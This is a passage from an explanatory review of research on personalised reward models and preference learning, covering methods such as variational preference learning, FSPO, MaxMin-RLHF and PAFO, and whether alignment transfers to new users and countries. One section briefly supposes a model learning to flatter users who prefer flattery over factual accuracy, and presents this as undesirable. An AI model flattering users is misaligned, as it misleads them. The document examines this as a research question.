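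The US groups also share members. A Hindu woman in the South belongs to three of them, so if the researchers hold out Hindus, her answers can still enter the training data through the other two. A further test avoids this overlap by using individuals instead of groups. For each of 15 survey topics, the researchers took 100 people who had answered 30 questions, trained on 40 of these people and tested on the other 60. Given 12 of a new person's answers, the method predicted the other 18 more accurately than the alternatives did, but the alternatives again did not include predicting the average answer.

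### Compressing a person's choices into a code

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use two networks in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder takes several of a person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over codes, where a code z is a list of numbers describing the person. The reward model then scores a response given a code drawn from that distribution, so the reward is r(x, y, z). The code replaces the user weights, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features.

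Both networks train together to maximise

(log-probability of the person's choice) − β × (divergence of the code's distribution from a prior)

The prior is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the person's choices. The penalty pulls the encoder towards this prior when the choices contain little information. In the main language experiments, however, Poddar and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to zero.

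Those experiments used UltraFeedback, with simulated users who each cared about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The encoder received between two and eight of each user's choices. The accuracies below are for reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Simulated users | Pooled model | With a code for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

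The experiment with two types used only pairs on which the users disagreed, so no pooled model could beat chance, and a single choice was in principle enough to reveal a user's type. Four types were much harder to tell apart. A pooled reward model trained only on the honesty user's choices scored 77.0%, so a score of 61.5% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Every test user had the same tastes as one of the training users, so the encoder only had to recognise a familiar type. This was also true when the researchers reversed some of the users' answers. The method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the answers were wrong, which suggests that it could recognise a familiar type even from inconsistent answers. In a robot simulation with 100 users, each user ranked five places to put a bowl. The researchers could have created new types of user by holding out some of the 120 possible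 rankings, but they report no such test. On real PRISM participants, the method was less accurate than a pooled model.

### From synthetic people to real ones

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to write personalised responses. The prompt contains up to eight of a user's choices and a new question. Training uses a method similar to DPO to raise the odds of the response that this user prefers. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user based on the choices, then uses it to answer.

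No large dataset of real people's choices suited this training, so the researchers generated one with language models. They started from combinations of age, gender and location and wrote 30 personas for each, 1,500 in all. The personas had to differ from one another, but each also had to choose consistently, because otherwise a model couldn't use its past choices to predict its future ones.

Asking a model for ten answers to the same question gave little variety, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers instead asked for a list of viewpoints, then for an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might favour online videos and another a cooking class. This method lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several language models lowered it to 0.71.

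To make each persona's choices consistent, the researchers filled gaps in its description. If a description doesn't mention diet, the model that labels the choices may prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Whenever GPT-4o found a description too vague to decide between two responses, it picked one at random and added a line to the description that would justify the choice. It then relabelled the persona's comparisons using the finished description. The entropy of repeated labels, which measures their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which is like going from giving the same answer 66% of the time to 97%. The researchers also discarded labels that changed when the two responses swapped places. They regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, because some overlap helps a model apply what it learns from one user to another.

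GPT-4o, which was shown each persona's description, then judged responses for personas and questions held out of training. Singh and colleagues don't state how many of the 1,500 personas they held out.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Pooled preference training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
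| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training, which uses no information about the individual, achieved about two thirds of FSPO's gain over an even split. The rest of the gain is good evidence that the model learned to adapt to new personas from the same generator.

The researchers also recruited 50 real people, spread evenly across genders and continents. Each person chose between responses to 9 questions, then compared FSPO's response with a baseline's on 11 others. People preferred FSPO 68.2% of the time over the original model and 72.3% of the time over a model fine-tuned on the dataset's varied responses. The researchers matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints. All the training choices came from simulated people, so some of what the model learned from them transferred to real people.

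The ability to fit an individual may not be what transferred. FSPO's 68.2% win rate among real people could come entirely from responses that suit almost everyone, because neither baseline was the pooled preference model, which beat the original model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users. The study could have tested this by showing some participants FSPO responses based on another participant's choices. If those responses had done just as well, personalisation would not have been the cause.

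The paper calls diversity crucial for transfer to real users, but no experiment trains on fewer personas or more similar ones. In the ablations, halving each persona's data lowered the win rate from 82.6% to 78.3%, and giving one example instead of eight lowered it to 65.7%. An appendix reports 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, against 61.7% for a pooled model. The 82.8% figure is far above the other PRISM results on correctly formatted data, and the appendix doesn't describe how the researchers split the participants, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

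### Matching old tasks or solving new ones

A model that adapts from examples could be matching a new person to the people it saw in training, or it could be working out the person's preferences afresh. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) distinguished between these possibilities in a much simpler problem, where they could calculate exactly what each would predict.

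Each task is a list of eight weights, w, drawn from a normal distribution. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs x, each with the answer w · x plus noise, and the transformer predicts the answer for the next input. This is the factored reward with the features already known, except that the examples give noisy rewards instead of choices. The transformer is trained on a fixed set of M tasks and tested on new ones from the same distribution.

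The matching predictor assumes that w is one of the M training tasks. It estimates w as

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with p_i proportional to e^(−E_i / 2σ²)

where E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The alternative is ridge regression, which allows any weights but favours small ones. Matching is optimal if only the training tasks exist, and ridge regression is optimal for the whole normal distribution.

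Suppose the only training tasks are Ada, with weights (1, 0.5), and Ben, with weights (−1, 0.5). For Cleo, whose weights are (0.2, 1), matching gives an estimate of (2p − 1, 0.5), where p is the probability assigned to Ada. As Cleo gives more examples, p approaches 1 because Ada's weights are closer to Cleo's than Ben's are. The estimate therefore approaches Ada's weights, and its weight on warmth stays at 0.5. Ridge regression would approach Cleo's own weights. Covering the right directions in training is therefore enough for a method that fits new weights to known features, but not for one that matches new users to training users.

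With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer did about as well as matching, predicting well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its error on new ones fell gradually towards that of ridge regression. The effect of adding more examples of the same tasks changed at a sharp threshold. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra examples moved the transformer away from ridge regression, but with 32,768 or more, they moved it closer, even on tasks it had never seen.

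This is surprising because matching has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so above the threshold the transformer does worse on its training objective than it could. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process favours the more general solution. The threshold depends on the set-up. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, and it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. A stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

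### How much of the space must training cover?

All those new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the task space out of training. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length one, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. Each training set contained only tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction, the pole, and they trained 12 transformers with angles from 15° to 180°.

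Below about 120°, a transformer did well on new tasks inside its training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, including on the side opposite the pole. When the answers were noisy, this change happened at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a region of 90° contains half the sphere's surface, 120° contains about 94%, and 135° more than 99%. Transformers therefore had to be trained on nearly the whole sphere to perform reliably everywhere. But those trained within 45°, less than 1% of the surface, already had some success outside that region.

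Even the 15° region contains tasks that vary in all ten dimensions, so a missing direction can't explain the failures. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear formula, needs no training tasks and can find any of these weights from ten noise-free examples. The transformer failed because the fitting procedure it had learned worked only for weights like those in its training tasks. But with few examples, transformers trained on narrow regions beat least squares on new tasks from those regions, because they had learned which weights were likely.

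The weights were new, but every task was still linear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that transformers may struggle when the examples come from a kind of function absent from training. The transformer behaves as if it had picked a kind of function from its training and adjusted it to fit the examples. A model trained on people who always want more detail, or always want less, might fail in this way with someone who wants summaries of about 50 words.

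### From regression to people

The regression results show that a model can adapt well to most new users just by matching them to raters from its training. If the raters are numerous and varied, nearly everyone resembles one of them or a mixture of several. Whether the model is only matching matters for someone like Cleo, and tests that reuse the training users' tastes can't detect it.

Goddard and colleagues' pole can represent a preference that raters share. If every training task lies within 90° of it, every simulated rater has that preference at least slightly. At 120°, where transfer became reliable, 47% of the training tasks had a negative weight on the pole, some as low as −0.5. If this carries over to people, a model trained on raters who nearly all like warmth may adapt poorly to a user who dislikes it, however many other ways the raters differ.

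We can't tell from the thresholds in the regression results whether 1,500 personas are too few or more than enough, because the data and the models differ. At 32,768 tasks, each task supplied about 62,500 training examples, while a PRISM participant supplies about 41 pairs. Having so little data per rater could help, because with too few tasks the transformer first moved towards ridge regression and turned to matching only later in training. But a choice carries much less information than a numerical answer, so the model has to rely more on what it learned from the raters. A language model also starts with some ability to adapt, which the regression transformers did not have before training.

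Researchers could look for a threshold by training the same model on, for example, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 raters, with several amounts of data per rater, and testing every version on the same new users. Above a threshold, extra data from the same raters should improve predictions for new users, while below it, extra data should make them worse, or at least closer to those of a matching predictor built from the raters' own reward models. The simulated users of Barreto and colleagues would suit a first attempt, because researchers know each one's tastes exactly. A rise in accuracy with the number of raters would not by itself be evidence of a threshold, since a model that just matches new users to raters also improves when it has more raters to match.

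## When does the shared part encode the majority's values?

Suppose 90 out of 100 raters value only feature A of a response, such as detail, and the other ten value only feature B, such as warmth. The two features vary independently and by the same amount, and everyone's taste is equally strong. The model may serve a new user badly if that user values only B, even though ten raters had exactly this taste. This can have several causes, and more data or a balanced sample fixes only some of them.

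### Ninety users and ten users

One cause is pooling the labels. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, a pooled reward model learns a reward proportional to 0.9A + 0.1B, which matches no rater's tastes. B decides which of two responses scores higher only if they differ more than nine times as much in B as in A. If people choose without error, the model correctly predicts 96% of choices by users who value A and 54% by users who value B.

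Having too few shared directions causes a different failure. Suppose each user has a personal weight, but the model has only one direction to apply it to. A direction at an angle θ from A captures, on average, this share of the raters' tastes, measured by squared length:

0.9 cos²θ + 0.1 sin²θ

This is largest when θ is zero, so training with squared error picks A alone, which explains none of what the ten want. For the new user, the model can fit only a weight on A, and the right weight is zero. It therefore predicts 50% of this person's choices correctly, whether it has ten examples or ten thousand.

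The calculation is the same as in principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data by the few directions that capture most of the variation, but without subtracting the average first. The single direction matches one taste entirely, so with 51 raters for A and 49 for B, it would still be A. Strength of taste also matters, because the weights are squared. If the ten cared more than three times as strongly as the ninety, the direction would switch to B. Choices are a poor measure of strength, though, because a person who already picks B every time can't pick it more often.

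With two shared directions, the model can represent both tastes, but the data cover B less well. The average squared weight on B is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in a balanced sample, so the part of the transfer bound that comes from learning the features is five times larger. Offsetting that takes about 25 times as much data. Simply counting labels gives a lower estimate of five times as much data, because ten raters supply a fifth as many labels about B as fifty would. On either estimate, enough data from the same mix of people solves this problem.

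The last cause is a rule like LoRe's, which requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If a model has directions for A and B and a new user dislikes A, the closest it can get is to put all the weight on B, which predicts nothing about this person's choices. Balancing the raters between A and B wouldn't help.

The table compares the designs when labels are unlimited and people choose without error.

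| Design | Raters for A and B | Accuracy for users who value A | Accuracy for users who value B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90 and 10 | 96% | 54% |
| Pooled model | 50 and 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Personal weights, one direction | 90 and 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Personal weights, two directions | 90 and 10 | 100% | 100% |

Balancing the sample for a pooled model only moves the errors from one group to the other. If the later users are still 90% A, average accuracy falls from 92% to 75%. With personal weights and one direction, a balanced sample leaves no single best direction to learn, because A, B and every direction between them each capture exactly half of the raters' tastes. Balance helps most when the model already has enough directions but too little data to estimate the rare direction.

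### What a pooled reward model ranks first

A pooled model doesn't have to be linear, and a large one can learn any reward function, but it still combines people's preferences according to a particular rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for cases where something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is, isn't an input to the reward model. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same order.

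Borda count usually favours a large majority, but it differs from majority rule. Suppose a majority ranks P first, Q second and R third, while everyone else ranks Q first, R second and P last. If the majority's share is s, P's Borda score is s and Q's is 1 − s/2, so P wins only if s is above two thirds. With a 90% majority, P wins by 0.90 to 0.55. With a 60% majority, Q wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though most people prefer P to both Q and R. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that pooled preference learning inherits from Borda count.

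When a new user comes from the raters' population and nothing else is known about them, the top-ranked response is the one they are most likely to prefer to a random alternative. If ninety raters prefer A and ten prefer B, a response rich in A is the best guess, and it suits nine out of ten new users. The ranking reflects the raters' proportions even when the new user comes from a population with different ones.

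Borda count also gives little weight to how much is at stake for each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that 20% of students have low incomes, and that the information has a value of 10 for each of them and −1 for each of the others, because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 1.2 per student, but 80% of the feedback goes against it.

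Pooled learning ranks responses by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because students disagree about it far more than about most other advice.

In general, no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose people choose P over Q 55% of the time. If everyone chooses P at that rate, its average reward is higher than Q's by 0.20. But the overall rate is also 55% if 90% of people choose P 61% of the time and the other 10% choose it only 1% of the time. In that case, Q has the higher average reward, by 0.06. Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help distinguish these cases, because both produce the same overall rate.

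Knowing which labels came from the same person can help. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then approximately correct DPO's training objective for that variation. If every type of user labels every pair of responses, they can find the best policy for the average reward exactly, but their training loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the language model directly can use the other pairs and still find that policy. If some users value A, the others value B, and none make errors in their choices, this loss discards half the data.

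### The alternatives matter too

A response's Borda count depends on which responses raters compare it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common user types and three responses, whose rewards are below.

| Response | Reward for the first type | Reward for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. DPO also favours it over response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common. If response 3's share rises to 4%, DPO favours response 1 instead, although no one's preferences have changed. More labels wouldn't correct this, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

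Borda count can also favour a response that few people strongly prefer. In another example from the same paper, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but they narrowly win, with 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. When raters split into opposing camps, pooling can therefore teach the model a compromise that suits neither.

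The researchers found a similar effect in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate rewards for three political groups. Borda count ranked the third of four answers first, though no group ranked it higher than second. The average reward ranked the fourth answer, "not at all likely", first. A modest change in how often each alternative appeared changed Borda count's winner.

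A reward model can at least record where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which half the labels favor helpful responses and half favor harmless ones. In one version of the model, differences between responses accounted for at least 77% of the variation in reward when it was trained on either half alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop appeared even though the training data did not indicate that there were two kinds of label.

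They then scored each response by a pessimistic value near the bottom of its distribution. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Another version of their model, with pessimistic scoring, did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The same approach could steer a model away from responses that a minority of raters strongly dislike. But the disagreement was between two sets of labelling instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects differences between people. The method also can't identify what a particular new user wants.

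### Whose opinions do existing reward models match?

The theory doesn't predict which people a real reward model will favour, since developers seldom know how their raters are divided. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) audited seven open reward models. Each model scored the possible answers to opinion questions, and Yang converted the scores into a distribution over answers and compared it with real people's answers. One dataset covered 493 questions from American surveys, with respondents in 60 overlapping demographic groups.

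Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model, and ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM participants, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups by alignment was more consistent across models. On the American surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups. It was as high as 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

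These results don't fit the simple account that reward models side with the largest or most powerful groups. Part of the pattern could come from how the match is measured. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would match a group with evenly split opinions better than a group with firm opinions, and people with extreme views tend to have firm ones. The audit also doesn't trace the pattern to the raters, but it suggests that switching to another reward model often leaves the same groups badly matched. Describing the target group in the prompt didn't remove the bias either.

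### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a pooled reward must differ from the reward of a group with distinct preferences. With two groups, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and a group's own is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how much the two groups' choices differ, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. For the ninety users who value A, 1 − η is 0.1. For the ten who value B it is 0.9, so their minimum error is nine times as large. In a demonstration with film reviews, most simulated users wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

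Their remedy first fits a separate reward model to each group, sorting raters into groups by their choices if necessary. It then trains one language model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently receives the least, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Maximising the lowest reward can greatly reduce the majority's reward. Suppose ninety users value feature A, ten value feature B, and a response has to divide its length between the two. Each user's reward is the fraction spent on the feature they value. Maximising the average reward gives all the space to A, so the ninety get 1 and the ten get 0. Maximising the lowest reward splits the space equally, so everyone gets 0.5 and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If one response can contain plenty of both features, the two groups' preferences no longer conflict and the majority avoids most of this loss.

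Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward in one group changes none of its predicted choices. But it can change which group appears worst off, and therefore what the language model learns to do. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem. An objective based on the worst-off group also needs a way to put different people's rewards on the same scale.

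The minimum is also taken only over the groups in the training data. This gives some protection to a new user from one of those groups, even if the model doesn't know which one, but none to a new user from any other group.

### Borrowing what the majority can teach

Separate reward models also cause problems for small groups, because each model learns only from its own group's labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF brought it close to parity with the majority. The paper's proposed method learns shared features from everyone's labels and gives each group its own non-negative weights on them. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it then optimises for the worst-off group.

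They tested it on simulated groups whose preferences partly overlapped. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the mathematics task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief explanations and the minority detailed ones. In the dialogue task, both groups valued helpfulness, and the majority also valued harmlessness. The table gives average scores, which aren't comparable between tasks.

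| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |

In the first two tasks, both groups' average scores improved at these shares. With film reviews and a 1% minority, the new method closed about 45% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and a model trained on the minority's and majority's true rewards. However, the percentage of responses that beat those of the model trained on true rewards rose only from 21% to 25% for the minority and fell from 27% to 21% for the majority. With a 5% minority, it rose by less than one percentage point for the minority and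 fell from 34% to 15% for the majority.

The result was weakest in dialogue, where the minority's average score improved slightly but the majority's fell by 0.21. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF overtook SharedRep-RLHF once the minority was large enough to learn from directly. At a 20% share, MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.296 for the minority and SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.270.

The mathematics scores are also erratic. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scored 0.239 with 1% of the data but only 0.137 with 5%. More minority data shouldn't lower the score that much, so differences between training runs are probably larger than the reported margins of about 0.003. The comparisons also include no ordinary pooled model, so we can't tell how much either method gained over standard practice.

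Mukherjee and colleagues state that each group's error shrinks with the total number of labels rather than with the group's own, but their proof wrongly treats the groups' errors as if they were all the same. All these experiments have two groups and at least two shared directions, so training can give each group its own direction. If it does, the model learns nothing about the minority from the majority's labels, and the guarantee can't hold. Gradient-based training may still share useful features in practice, but there would be better reason to expect this if there were fewer directions than groups.

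### Rare tastes under personalised models

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found that a model that adapts to each user often still has this problem, even though it doesn't have to settle on one reward. They measured how common each simulated user's preferences were, then compared accuracy for common and rare preferences.

In the paper's version of PersonalLLM, 100 users had preferences based on ten reward models, and the minority was the 15 users whose preferences agreed least with everyone else's. In a second dataset, DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five answer styles. The business and academic styles together accounted for 85% of users, and the other three accounted for 5% each.

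Their own method first trains a personalised model on everyone, then trains a separate copy of that model on each minority group to specialise in that group's tastes. Finally, it trains a single model to match the right specialist's score difference for each pair of responses. This final model receives a user's identifier and some of their past choices, so it doesn't need group labels after training.

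| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned input for each user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same, with extra weight on minority labels | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
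| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Two of the personalised models did worse for the PersonalLLM minority than the pooled model did. On DSP, the pooled model was right only 31.5% of the time for the minority, much worse than chance. Each DSP pair sets a user's preferred style against one of the other four, chosen at random, and for a minority user, two of those four are majority styles. A model that always picks the majority style, and chooses at random when neither response has one, would be right 25% of the time for these users. The pooled model's accuracy is close to that, so it had learned the majority's preferences well and applied them to everyone.

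Most of PAFO's large gain over the pooled model comes from giving each user a learned input. Compared with a simpler model that also has this input, PAFO was 4.7 points more accurate for the PersonalLLM minority and 4.8 for the DSP minority, with no loss for the majority. It beat giving minority labels more weight by 1.7 points on each dataset. The PersonalLLM minority has only 15 users with 20 test choices each, so 1.7 points there is five more correct predictions out of 300. A better argument for PAFO is that it didn't reduce accuracy for the DSP majority, whereas giving minority labels more weight lowered it by two points.

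Specialist models, trained further on minority data alone, show how much accuracy was left to gain for minority users. On PersonalLLM, this training raised the minority's accuracy to 86.7% but cut the majority's to 74.5%. On DSP, the majority's accuracy fell to 49.4%. PAFO's single model kept about a third of the specialists' improvement for minority users.

PAFO doesn't directly address new users. Its PersonalLLM tests used new choices by the same 100 people, each of whom already had a learned input, and every minority style in DSP appeared in training. SharedRep-RLHF also trained on both groups it served. Neither paper left a group out of training, so their results concern minorities whom developers have already found and sampled.

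### When the majority's standard is the right one

Shirali and colleagues point out that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If A is factual accuracy and B is flattery, a model that doesn't learn to satisfy the ten users who prefer B may be better than one that does. A new user may also want what the majority wants. Someone who asks about a drug dose probably wants the correct answer in their preferred style, and someone from a small group can share most of the majority's preferences.

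There is also a practical case for using the shared part alone, because an estimate of a person's tastes based on little feedback can be less accurate than the average. For real new users, the population direction improved accuracy but personal deviations did not. In the example, predicting from A alone is right for 95% of choices, because it is right for all choices by users who value A and half of those by users who value B. A personalised model has to be more accurate than that to justify asking people for feedback.

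But a shared direction can arise in two ways. Ada and Ben disagreed about detail and both liked warmth, so their population direction contained only what they had in common. The ninety and the ten have nothing in common, yet averaging their weights also produces a population direction, 0.9A + 0.1B. High average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the test in which Eldagla and colleagues split people into two halves and found that each half's direction worked for the other. Random halves of these hundred users would each contain about 45 who value A and five who value B, so their directions would also agree.

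A more informative test would plot a shared model's accuracy for each held-out user against how often other people agree with that user's choices. If accuracy is similar across users, the model has probably learned something people share. If it falls steeply for users who often disagree with others, the model has learned the majority's preferences. The test requires many people to judge the same responses, so Community Alignment would suit it better than PRISM.

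## Does alignment carry over to countries and cultures left out of training?

A model can serve a user from outside its training population if that user's tastes combine features that the raters' tastes already cover. Extending this to whole countries assumes that people everywhere care about much the same things, and that countries differ mainly in how much weight they give to each. If so, a model trained on raters from some countries only has to learn how people in the others weigh those things. That won't be enough if people in a left-out country care about something that no rater cared about, or mean something different by the same answer.

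In the best-known case for a common structure of values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and developed a questionnaire to measure them across cultures. People's answers formed a similar pattern in samples from many countries. People who give more weight to power tend to give less to equality, while values with similar motives, such as tradition and conformity, tend to rise and fall together. Countries with very different priorities can therefore share the same underlying dimensions. This makes it plausible that alignment transfers to countries left out of training, but it doesn't test that, because the ten values are much broader than the features that lead someone to prefer one response to a request over another.

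### Do the same answers mean the same thing?

To compare values across countries, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Take a question about trust in strangers, and suppose that people's answers follow the formula

answer = baseline + slope × trust

If the baseline is 2 in one country and 1 in another, and the slope is 1 in both, two people with a trust of 5, one in each country, will answer 7 and 6. The second country's translation may just use a stronger word for "trust", but a researcher comparing averages would conclude that people there trust strangers less. If the slope in the second country is zero, answers there don't depend on trust, so they can't be used to measure it.

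The formula has the same form as the factored reward, with trust as the user weight and the slope as the feature. A country where people trust less needs a different weight, but a representation learned elsewhere is wrong for a country with a different slope, because that country needs a different feature.

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested value scales from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, and found that the scales were not comparable across many of those countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes an earlier attempt at a similar test in which the statistical models never converged because the countries differed too much.

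Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, whose scales were in question, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argue that researchers should judge a scale mainly by how well it correlates with the things it should, such as how democratic a country is. Welzel objects in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a response published by Rudnev, that tests of internal coherence often lead scholars to reject scales that correlate strongly in this way. Welzel and three colleagues returned to the argument in *Non-invariance?* (2021). Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the Welzel team's key arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect.

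External links may be enough for ranking countries, but they are not enough for a model that has to serve one person, because the same answer can mean different things about individuals in different countries even when a scale ranks those countries sensibly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found signs of this in language models given descriptions of people's values based on ten survey items. The ten items together improved predictions for every country. But the postmaterialist index, which measures whether people put goals like free speech above order and stable prices, greatly improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

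### Seventeen countries held out

A model that predicts the answers to each question directly doesn't need comparable scales. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022. Each prompt names a country and gives a question with lettered options. The model is trained so that the probability it assigns to each letter matches the share of respondents in that country who chose that option.

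They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions. They held out 61 questions about politics and 17 countries in two overlapping groups. One group has eight African countries and the other has eleven medium-income countries from several continents, with Nigeria and Morocco in both. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

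Leaving African countries out of training did not make the predictions for them any worse, but scores were clearly lower on new questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the African countries' score on familiar questions rose from 0.650 before training to 0.881 after it. On new questions, it rose from 0.589 to 0.783, compared with 0.777 for the training countries after training. The other Llama model and the two Vicuna models showed the same pattern, with African scores equal to those of the training countries or up to 0.003 higher.

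The lack of close neighbours in training didn't clearly matter either. Training included Arab countries such as Jordan and Iraq, which are similar to Egypt and Tunisia, but no country in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet the models picked the most popular answer most often for Ethiopia and Nigeria on familiar questions, and their accuracy on new questions fell most for countries like Egypt and Tunisia.

The improvement also carried over to a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on that survey rose from 0.613 to 0.755 for the held-out medium-income countries and from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries.

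However, the researchers held these countries out only from the survey training. The models had already read about Ethiopia and Nigeria in the text they learned language from. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared 43 countries and found that countries a model represents similarly tend to report similar values. The models' arrangement of countries matched the survey at least as well as geographical distance did. A model can therefore infer something about people's values from their country's name, even if no one from that country took part in training. This would help less with a small community that people rarely write about.

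### How much did the country's name matter?

A model could improve on a held-out country just by learning how people in general answer each question. To test for this, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Countries and questions | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, right country named | Share of the gain achieved with a random country |
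|---|---|---|---|---|
| African, familiar | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 76% |
| African, new | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 | 84% |
| Medium-income, familiar | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 76% |
| Medium-income, new | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 90% |
| Training countries, new | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 89% |

About three quarters of the gain on familiar questions did not depend on the country, and the share was higher on new questions. Most of what transferred was therefore common across countries, including how people tend to use the answer options. The rest of the gain is evidence that the model could also adapt to a country it had not trained on. On new questions, naming the right country added 0.032 for African countries and 0.021 for the training countries.

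The shares differ a lot between models. The next table averages all five tests for each of the seven.

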